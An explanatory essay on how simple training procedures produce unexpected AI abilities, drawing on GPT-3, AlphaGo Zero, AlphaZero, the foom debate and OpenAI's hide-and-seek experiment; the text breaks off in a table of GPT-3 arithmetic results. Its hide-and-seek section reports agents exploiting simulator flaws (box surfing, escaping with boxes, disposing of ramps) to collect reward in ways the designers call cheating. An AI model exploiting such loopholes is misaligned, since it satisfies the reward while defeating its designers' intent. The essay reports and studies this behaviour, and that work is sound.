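# Surprising capabilities from simple AI training, and what they mean for forecasting and oversight

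## The argument that simple training can produce unexpected abilities

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The networks behind ChatGPT and its competitors have billions or trillions of them. Developers write a training procedure that sets these numbers automatically, run it on a large computer, and then find out what the resulting network can do. The procedure can be described briefly as one quantity to reduce, one rule for reducing it, and a supply of data or experience. Some systems trained this way can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, although none of these abilities is part of that description.

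Several researchers argue from this pattern that nobody can tell what a future system will be able to do from the procedure that will make it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls AI "grown more than designed" and admits that the results of the company's large training runs sometimes surprise it. If he is right, it is harder to forecast AI and to check a system before people use it.

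### How training works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) describe training as a loop in which the model predicts the next word at each position in a large body of text and is adjusted to reduce its error. The right answer is the word that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

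The error needs a number, and that number is the loss. For each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the logarithm, and flip the sign. The loss is the average of these values, as the technical publisher Manning explains in a chapter on pretraining. Suppose the text continues with three tokens, "cat", "sat" and "down", and the model had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and their average is 1.386. This is the model's log-perplexity on the three tokens, which is another name for its cross-entropy loss. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, here exactly 4: on average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. (With logarithms to base 2 the three values are 1, 2 and 3 bits and the average is 2 bits. The perplexity is still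 4.)

To update the model, the computer first calculates, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone changed slightly. It then changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss

If one such update raised the probability of "down" from 0.125 to 0.25 and left the other two unchanged, the loss would drop from 1.386 to 1.155 and the perplexity from 4 to about 3.2. The loop then repeats with more text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, so the total is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

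Predicting text in this way is called pretraining. It is usually the largest stage of training, and it produces the base model. Everything after that is post-training. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good conversation, or use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and an update makes the rewarded attempts more likely. For example, a model might write twenty solutions to a mathematics problem. A program then checks the final answers, and the update favours the token sequences that led to correct ones. In games, the system can learn by the same method while playing against copies of itself, which is called self-play. The reward determines which outcomes count as good but not how to reach them. Pretraining also leaves the method open, and this shared feature is the one that matters here.

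How much pretraining and post-training each contribute is unsettled. In his second essay of 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki credits pretraining with creating the abilities that are hard to predict. He treats prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly as elicitation, meaning ways of getting a model to show what it can already do, though he calls this picture simplified. According to the summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that developers increasingly get their improvements from post-training. Pachocki also grants that chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, adds a great deal of ability without lowering perplexity at all. An argument about surprising abilities therefore has to cover both stages, not just the pretraining loss.

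### From a short recipe to an unlisted ability

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped only for a while. As computers got cheaper, these programs were overtaken by search and learning, general methods that could make use of more computation. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of most researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Sutton advised researchers to build systems that can make discoveries themselves, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

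His essay is about what works and does not address surprise. It also picks fields where the general methods won, so it offers no estimate of how often they lose. But a designer who follows its advice and leaves the discoveries to the system does not know beforehand what they will be. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives examples from language models. No programmer tells a model that apples grow on trees or that the verb "bring" needs an object, yet trained models have learned both. Programmers specify the algorithm that learns from data, and what it learns ends up spread over billions of numbers that look random.

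*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the fullest early explanation of why reducing an average prediction error should produce anything as useful as arithmetic. It describes an imagined training run. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning letter frequencies and spaces brings that down to about 5. Spelling, punctuation and plurals bring it to between 3 and 4, though the output is still gibberish, and learning which words tend to occur together takes it below 3. Around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, a sample can pass for human writing for a few sentences, but it may contradict itself later, for example by treating a living character as dead ten sentences on. People doing the same guessing task reach about 0.7. By that level, the simple patterns have all been learned, and the remaining error comes from text that takes knowledge or reasoning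 to predict, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts or who in a story is deceiving whom.

Gwern also gives a reason why a network would learn a method and not only a list of answers. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take, so early in training, memorising is the easier way to lower the loss. But it cannot store every sum that appears, explicitly or implicitly, across a large part of the internet. With enough text, the general procedure becomes the most compact way to predict the sums.

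This argument explains only why it could happen, and the bit counts are rough. Gwern says the reasoning had never convinced him before GPT-3. A model good enough at prediction would have to understand what it reads, but the available text and computers might not have been enough for a real network to become that good. It might have kept learning only trivia. GPT-3's results changed his mind, especially its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which OpenAI had not designed it to do. He came to favour what he called the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that simple networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour as they grow, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The rival view, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, was that researchers would have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, with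 few surprises until they put the parts together.

In the imagined training run, the loss gives little warning of new abilities because improvements that any reader would notice at once may have little effect on it. Gwern estimates that always matching pronouns to names, rather than guessing "he" or "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Avoiding subtler failures, such as losing track of who is alive, lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. A model can therefore gain an ability that matters a great deal to people while the loss curve that developers are watching barely moves.

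The curve itself is fairly predictable. Using a formula fitted to earlier models, Gwern put GPT-3's loss at about 1.73 and calculated that a thousand times more compute would bring it to about 1.24. He wrote that he did not know what a model at 1.24 would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did. Six years later Pachocki wrote in OpenAI's essay on perplexity that it had not been at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, went further and said that no one on Earth had predicted it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a round-up of reactions, reproduces his remark. None of the three surveyed people's forecasts, so their statements reflect only what well-placed observers had come across.

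People can also discover an ability long after models acquire it. CSET gives the example of asking a model to think step by step, which makes it much better at mathematical tasks with no further training. Models had that capacity before anyone knew to ask for it. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test doesn't rule the ability out, because a better prompt might have succeeded.

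In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, drew on the 1972 physics essay "More Is Different" and used the word emergence for "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale", as quoted by CSET. For example, a little uranium does nothing dramatic, but enough of it packed closely together sustains a chain reaction. Other changes of this sort are gradual, as when traffic slows as a road fills up. Emergence makes it less reliable to forecast by extending trends, which most engineers would do with good reason. If new kinds of behaviour keep appearing as systems grow, that is itself a trend, and anyone who extends it should expect some other trends to break. Extrapolation is still useful for some things, such as predicting the loss curve.

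The argument so far would hold even if AI developed slowly, but its last step is about pace. In *An Alien Mind* Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the past three, with AI systems doing more and more of the work on their successors. In the later essay he doubts that research on controlling and monitoring such systems can keep up if pretraining accelerates as much as it might. According to CSET, almost a year passed after the release of GPT-4 before researchers had designed and run trials of whether it would help someone plan a biological attack. (It did not seem to.) If developers released a new model every six months, results that took a year would apply to a model two generations old. A developer can gain time by holding back a finished model while the tests run, at least against harms that begin only with release.

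### Whether the recipe is simple

People who train large models object, with good reason, that a working setup only looks simple. The objective must leave the network no easy way to score well without learning much. Predicting the next token meets this requirement, but many alternatives don't. The data must contain endless learnable structure and repeat rare facts often enough, in different words, for the network to learn them. The architecture, meaning the layout of the network's calculations, must keep signals from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through dozens of layers. The update rule given above is also too crude at large scale, where developers use refinements such as the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step for each parameter using running averages of past slopes. A bug that slightly leaks the token to be predicted into the network's input may do no visible harm in a small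 model but ruin a large one. On this view, the description is short because decades of work went into finding out what to leave out, and someone who merely makes a network bigger will usually fail.

This is persuasive as history, and the advocates of scaling concede parts of it. Sutton notes that modern vision systems keep a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. Pachocki acknowledges that the new algorithms took ingenuity, but he regards them mostly as discoveries made on the way to larger computers. Gwern is the least impressed by them and thinks older recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at greater expense.

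The objection is to the word "simple", but the argument needs only a narrower claim, that the choices which make training work do not specify the abilities that result. This looks right for the architecture and the optimiser. The optimiser Adam, for example, has no setting for translation. The claim is only partly right for the data, because developers now select and commission text and exercises to improve mathematics and programming, and are not surprised when this works. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models stronger at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but has chosen other priorities. So the argument fits GPT-3, which learned from a broad range of internet text, better than it fits a 2026 model whose developers had particular skills in mind. Even now, the choice of data leaves open how good the model will get, at what point in training, and what else it will learn.

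### What counts as a surprise

An ability can be unexpected in three ways. A surprise of timing is an ability that appears earlier or later than somebody expected. A surprise of abruptness is an ability that goes from nearly absent to good over a small increase in scale or training. CSET gives the example of adding three-digit numbers, which language models did poorly up to a certain size and then suddenly did well. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from scoring each answer as entirely right or entirely wrong. A surprise of kind is an ability nobody had thought to look for.

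An ability can surprise people by arriving early, by improving abruptly, or by being one that nobody thought to measure. These surprises can occur separately. For example, an ability may improve smoothly for years on a widely watched test and still reach a given level long before forecasters expected. The surprises also call for different precautions. Better forecasting helps with timing, and finer measurement may reveal gradual improvement where there seemed to be an abrupt jump, so that people can see it coming. Neither helps much with an ability that nobody thought to measure.

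All three presuppose an expectation, and expectations are easy to revise after the event, so a surprise counts for much more when the expectation was written down beforehand. Gwern's follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), recalls that people scoffed at GPT-3 when the paper came out in May 2020, and that within half a year researchers were explaining that they had predicted it all along. Gwern takes a side in this dispute, and the passage doesn't name any of these researchers. His own expectation was also recorded late. In 2020 he wrote that he had expected the gains from scaling to be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters, which GPT-3 passed without trouble, but he wrote this after GPT-3 already existed.

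The follow-up is useful because it records Gwern's expectations, which he later annotated. He had forecast that the largest technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. ChatGPT came out that November and the companies rushed to follow, and he marks this forecast as his most important mistake. He had also expected that adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, would simply stop working on the largest vision models. His 2025 note reads "not yet proven" and adds that researchers had dropped the question, so this is at best an unclear case of an ability arriving later than expected. He also predicted at least one development that no one would foresee, but a prediction that broad is hard to get wrong.

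That last entry points to a difficulty with surprises of kind. If nobody imagined an ability, there is no forecast of when it would appear to compare with the outcome. The nearest substitute is the list of tests that people were running at the time. For GPT-3 those were the standard language benchmarks, and Gwern judged that nothing in the raw scores would have led a reader to expect what users found when they began using it.

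## AlphaGo Zero and the hide-and-seek agents

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Computers took much longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 250, so a program can't get far by trying every sequence of moves. It also can't tell who is ahead by counting pieces. Researchers discussed for years when a computer would beat a top professional, and a few guessed publicly. This makes Go a better case than GPT-3 for testing whether a result was surprising, because few people had tried to forecast GPT-3's abilities.

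### Forecasts about computer Go

In 2014 a reporter asked Rémi Coulom when a Go program would beat a top professional without a head start. Coulom had written Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest programs of the time, and invented the search method that most of its rivals used. He answered "I think maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that programs had been gaining about one dan (a grade of playing strength) per year, and estimated that at that rate they would beat the world champion in about a decade.

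DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Coulom and Bostrom had therefore overestimated the wait by about eight years. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, was much closer, having also predicted about ten years, but in 2007.

It is less clear what experts in general had expected. After the result against Fan Hui came out, the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) reported that most AI researchers had thought the milestone could be close to a decade away, but it cited no survey. Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay from just before the match with Lee, that he knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on the question. He and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic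 well before the announcement. He also pointed to a gathering of game-AI specialists about a year earlier as evidence that others expected the milestone sooner.

So AlphaGo's timing surprised some well-informed people, perhaps most, but not everyone. The trend that Bostrom extended came from the work of a small community of programmers, several of whom worked on Go alongside other jobs. DeepMind, by contrast, ran AlphaGo on 176 graphics processors for the games against Fan Hui. A forecast based on the old rate of progress could not account for a wealthy laboratory taking up the problem.

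### How AlphaGo Zero learns

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved it through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the next program, AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability *p* for every possible move and a number *v* that estimates the result. A *v* near +1 means a likely win for the player whose turn it is, and a *v* near −1 a likely loss. The parameters are random at first, so both outputs start out useless.

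Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position, which build up a tree of possible continuations. At every branch, a simulation follows the move with the highest total of an average and a bonus. The average is taken over the values of all the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The bonus favours moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried:

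bonus = constant × *p* × √(visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Suppose the constant is 1 and the simulations have made 100 visits to the moves from a position. A move with a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits gets a bonus of 0.08, while a move with a probability of 0.1 and no visits gets a bonus of 1. The next simulation will therefore follow the untried move, unless the other move has an average above 0.92. As visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the choice depends more on the averages.

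When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the resulting *v* to the average for every move on the path that led there. After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. A move that the network rated highly but that leads to bad positions ends up with few visits, so π is usually a better guide than *p*.

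The program plays a move according to π, searches again for the other side, and carries on to the end of the game. For the first 30 moves it picks in proportion to the visit counts, which keeps the games varied, and after that it plays the most visited move. The rules then determine the winner. Every stored position gets a result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training changes the parameters θ to reduce this loss:

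loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If the player won and the network had given a *v* of 0.2, this term is 0.64. The middle term, summed over all moves, is the cross-entropy from language-model training, except that the target is the whole distribution π rather than a single correct token. If the search gave three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network gave them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the term is 0.986. It would fall to 0.802 if the network matched the search. The last term is 0.0001 times the sum of the squares of all the parameters, a small penalty that discourages the network from fitting chance patterns in the data.

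Each round of training moves the network's initial judgement closer to the result of a 1,600-simulation search. The next search uses the improved network, so it produces better results, which become the new training target. The rules of Go determine each game's result, *z*, so training cannot simply reinforce the network's own mistakes. Each new version also plays 400 games against the best version so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55 percent of them.

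Silver and colleagues list the knowledge DeepMind built into the program: the rules, the scoring system, the grid shape of the board and the fact that a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original. They gave it no opening moves or tactical advice, and did not exclude even the obviously bad moves that earlier programs had ruled out. The rules are important because the search uses them to work out exactly which position follows from any move, and few tasks outside games come with such a perfect simulator.

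### What AlphaGo Zero learned

The first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games, with 700,000 updates on batches of 2,048 positions. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which its developers wrote was a surprise to them. That earlier version had taken several months to train. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero played it under the conditions of the original match and won 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

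AlphaGo Zero played matches on those four chips, but training needed far more. At roughly 200 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, 4.9 million games would take about twelve years if played one after another. To finish them in three days, DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once.

A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had started from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. The new program's strength still depended heavily on search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 percent of games, the full program reached 5,185. The same network without search reached 3,055, below the version that had beaten Fan Hui.

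Brundage reports that the president of the British Go Association called AlphaGo's original victory a "large, sudden jump in strength". That jump was from other developers' programs to DeepMind's. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly during training, so a researcher who measured it every few hours would have seen no abrupt change.

The order in which the program learned things was harder to predict. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours it was handling territory and the survival of groups. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Yet it was late to understand ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, which human beginners learn near the start. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games. This network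 was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training.

### The same method in chess and shogi

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same procedure to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. They called the program AlphaZero. They removed rotations and reflections, which are not valid in those games, and allowed for draws. They also dropped the 400-game check and kept updating one network. They used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random noise that makes the search try unusual moves, which they adjusted to the number of legal moves.

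AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a world-champion shogi program, after less than two. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 more to train the network. In 100-game matches, the fully trained program beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

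At least one person had predicted otherwise. In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, October 2017), gjm argued that the method would suit chess much less well. Counting pieces in chess takes little computation and is informative, so he expected a conventional program to win on equal hardware by searching further. Another commenter thought the method should work almost unchanged. When the results arrived, gjm called them impressive but pointed out that the hardware had not been equal. He roughly estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times Stockfish's raw processing power, and said Stockfish might have done about as well with the same amount. The results therefore didn't refute his forecast, which assumed equal hardware, although the method plainly worked in chess.

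AlphaZero's skill at one game also did not carry over to others. DeepMind used the same training procedure for each game but trained a separate network each time, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and what came afterwards

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence in his long-running dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over "foom", a scenario in which a single AI system improves so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson had held that an AI system's basic design matters less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised components that many companies would build and sell to one another. On that view, no one laboratory should pull far ahead.

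AlphaGo Zero seemed to Yudkowsky to count against all of this. Players had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind's program got stronger when its makers discarded that knowledge. One laboratory had done the work with a simple design and no market in components. In two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to beating them reliably. (In 2013 Crazy Stone had beaten a professional, but with a head start of four stones.) Yudkowsky had expected rapid gains to come from AI systems that improve themselves, but these gains came without self-improvement. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed. He also granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, but he argued that human players had needed centuries to build up their knowledge of the same closed system.

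Hanson replied that his claim concerned breadth. He accepted that an AI-based economy could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outperform everyone else across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that do one thing better than any human, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he considered AlphaGo Zero a welcome addition to them. But he argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and that most of the work is managing the complexity. He therefore saw one more tool as little evidence about whether a handful would ever be enough. He wrote that the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. The human brain was arguably one such system, and artificial ones would provide more evidence once they existed.

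Within two months, AlphaZero gave both of them some support. It showed that DeepMind's success was not limited to Go, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But chess and shogi are also two-player games with exact rules and no hidden information, so results in these three games are weak evidence for or against a claim about the economy.

Language models are a better test because they are much closer to the broad systems Hanson wanted to examine. Their training is simple at its core, and one network handles many kinds of task without a separately engineered part for each. This goes against Hanson's expectation that breadth would require great complexity, although the products companies build around these networks are complicated. His estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress also looks far too long now.

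Language models, however, support Hanson's view of the value of accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, but language models get most of their ability from text that people wrote. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay anticipated this in 2017, when he wrote that everything a Go player needs is on the board, whereas a general AI would have to learn most of what it knows from human testimony. Developers have since brought back training based only on whether answers are right or wrong, but they apply it to models already trained on a large part of the internet.

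No laboratory has so far pulled ahead as foom requires, either. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, returned to the essay after GPT-3 appeared and thought much of it also applied to that model. A year later, he judged that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of its competitors. Such a lead is valuable but temporary. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how simple the design of a broad system could be. The larger question of whether a single system could outgrow everyone else remains open, because none has come close.

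### A weakness that amateurs can exploit

Yudkowsky described the new Go programs as far beyond humans, which was right in ordinary play but turned out to have an exception. In 2022, researchers trained a network solely to beat KataGo, a very strong open-source program that had learned through self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The network plays Go so badly that an ordinary amateur can beat it, but it beats KataGo with one odd plan. It gets KataGo's stones to form a ring around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human amateurs have since learned the plan and used it to defeat top programs without a computer's help.

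The training method is probably the cause. A program that learns only from games against itself becomes good at the positions those games produce, and two strong copies rarely build a ring of this kind. The gap did not show up in the win rate or the Elo rating because these also came from games against similar opponents. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so outsiders could not check whether it had the same flaw. People who, like Coulom, had underestimated how soon programs would become superhuman then overestimated how reliable a superhuman program would be.

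### Hide-and-seek: the rules and the strategies

Go players knew what a computer's win would look like, though not when it would happen, but when OpenAI ran a self-play experiment with hide-and-seek, the researchers did not know what there was to find. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents playing the game in a three-dimensional arena. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps and three to nine boxes, with randomly placed walls. An agent could move, grab the nearest object in front of it, or lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it.

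A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents that went too far outside the arena lost 10 points. The researchers gave no reward for touching a box or a ramp. They trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the agents' behaviour.

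Six strategies appeared, each in response to the one before. The episode counts come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Team | Episodes played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | both | from the start |
| Building a fort out of boxes and walls | hiders | about 25 million |
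| Pushing a ramp to the fort and jumping in | seekers | about 100 million |
| Dragging the ramps to the edge and locking them | hiders | about 110 million |
| Riding on top of a box to the fort | seekers | about 380 million |
| Locking every box before building the fort | hiders | about 458 million |

The counts are approximate, and another part of the same paper gives 132 million episodes as the point when the hiders learned to lock the ramps. Still, about 270 million episodes passed between that strategy and the next new one. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had found nothing surprising up to that point and suspected that the system would develop no further. Baker and colleagues also write that they had believed defence against ramps would be the last stage.

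They were wrong because their simulator let an agent move by applying a force to itself even when it wasn't standing on the ground. A seeker could therefore climb a locked ramp, step onto a box next to it, grab the box, and push itself along, carrying the box with it. The researchers called this box surfing. They say in *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's account for a general audience, that they had not known the environment supported some of these strategies.

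Unlike the champion Go program, which was surprising because it arrived early, box surfing was an unexpected kind of behavior. The evidence that it was unexpected is weaker, since the researchers reported their expectations only after the result. Box surfing also looks obvious once someone explains the rule about forces, and a careful engineer who checked what each action allowed might have found it without training anything. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences were also unforeseen, but inspecting the rules of Go would not have revealed them.

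A variation on the experiment gives a clearer case, because the researchers designed it to produce a specific behaviour. They scattered 50 food pellets around the arena, rewarded the seekers for collecting them and penalised the hiders by the same amount. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. The hiders never did, and instead pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, then walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed, and a third followed at a distance and fetched a box once they were out of the way.

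### Exploits, scale and transfer

The agents found other ways to exploit flaws in the simulator. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists several from OpenAI's account. When there was no penalty for leaving the arena, some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Hiders also got rid of the ramps entirely by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The reward gave hiders no reason to prefer building a fort to exploiting a flaw in the physics if both kept them hidden, though the designers would call the second cheating.

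Some of the hide-and-seek agents' strategies appeared only when the training batches were large enough. Batch size here is the amount of experience used in each update, counted in sequences of ten time steps. With the default batch size of 64,000, the agents learned to lock the ramps away in 34 hours, and with 32,000 they needed only slightly more experience. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never learned to do this in the number of episodes allowed, though they might have in a longer run. Someone who had tried only the smaller sizes would have had no reason to expect the later strategies.

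Other design choices mattered as much. During training, a second network estimated how well each agent was doing. It received information about the whole arena, including what walls hid from the agents. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what an agent could see, the agents never got past using ramps with the same amount of computing. When they removed the random walls and had only one agent per team, the hiders learned only to run and to carry boxes as shields.

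The reward was a poor measure of what the agents had learned. When two competing teams are both improving, their scores can stay level while both learn a great deal, and a team's score can fall even when it has just found a better strategy. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues tracked the strategies by measuring how far agents moved boxes and ramps and counting how many they locked, but they knew which objects to track because they had watched the games.

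The researchers tried to measure the agents' abilities directly. They reset the last layer of the hide-and-seek agents' networks and trained the agents further on five new tasks in the same simulated world. For comparison, they did the same with new agents and with agents that had been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations at remembering how many boxes had gone behind each wall.

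In the fifth task, an agent had to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games, yet they learned this task a little more slowly than agents trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that the skill was too entangled with the rest of the game for further training to reuse it. On the tasks that involved handling boxes, agents from the first stage, before any had learned to use a tool, did about as well as agents from the last stage.

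## GPT-3 and abilities that appear as language models grow

AlphaGo Zero and the hide-and-seek agents each learned a single game. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned only to predict the next token of text from web pages, but people could try it on any task they could describe in a prompt. It usually did badly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-2 got 4 percent right on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. But it could translate a little between French and English, even though its training text included only about 10 megabytes of French. OpenAI had tried to filter out languages other than English because it feared that a model with 1.5 billion parameters was too small for them.

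### The same objective at a larger scale

Larger versions of GPT-2 had lower perplexity than smaller ones, which encouraged OpenAI to train a much bigger model, according to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023). OpenAI kept GPT-2's training objective and almost all of its architecture for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues describe the other changes as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the training text and the length of training. The full model has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. It trained each of the eight on 300 billion tokens of text, so differences between them come mostly from size.

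The loss fell about as much as the researchers had expected from earlier work. In smaller models it had followed a power law, with each tenfold increase in training compute reducing the loss by about the same percentage. The new models continued this trend over another hundredfold increase in compute, with hardly any deviation. On the Penn Tree Bank, a standard test text, perplexity fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3.

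Researchers disagreed about whether lower loss would bring better abilities. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that learning from a prompt would improve as strongly as the loss had, though they published this expectation together with their results. Before GPT-3 came out, other researchers had pointed out that a recent doubling in model size raised the best score on LAMBADA, a test in which a model reads a passage and predicts the last word, by only 1.5 percent. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. GPT-3 then raised the best score from 68 to 76 percent, and to 86 percent when its prompt included examples. A fair number of the LAMBADA passages had ended up in GPT-3's training data because of a filtering bug, but Brown and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect on the score.

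### Learning a task from the prompt

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on each task in three ways. The zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. The one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and the few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters don't change during these tests, so it learns from the examples only while reading the prompt and carries nothing over to the next one. This is called in-context learning.

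On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64 percent with no examples, 68 percent with one and 71 percent with many. The last score beat systems trained specifically for such questions, including one that could look up documents. Larger models also tended to benefit more from examples. On LAMBADA, a prompt that presented the task as filling in a blank raised the full GPT-3's score by 10 percentage points but lowered the smallest version's by almost 20, so a researcher with only small models would have rejected the prompt.

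It is hard to tell whether the model learns something new from the examples or only recognises a task from its training. Brown and colleagues invented some word puzzles to test this. In one, the model has to recover a word that has a random punctuation mark or space between adjacent letters. GPT-3 solved 8 percent of these with no examples, 45 percent with one and about 67 percent with a hundred. Such puzzles are rare in ordinary text, so the researchers concluded that the model seemed to learn the task from the prompt, though they could not rule out that its training data included something similar. None of the eight versions of the model could restore a word spelled backwards, a task that looks no harder to a person.

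### Arithmetic

The best-known result from GPT-3 is its arithmetic. Nobody trained it specifically to add. Brown and colleagues tested it on 2,000 random problems of each of ten types, written in plain English ("What is 48 plus 76?"), and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy on three-digit addition by model size. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent right, the version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full model got 80 percent.

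| Problem (few-shot) | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 8% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
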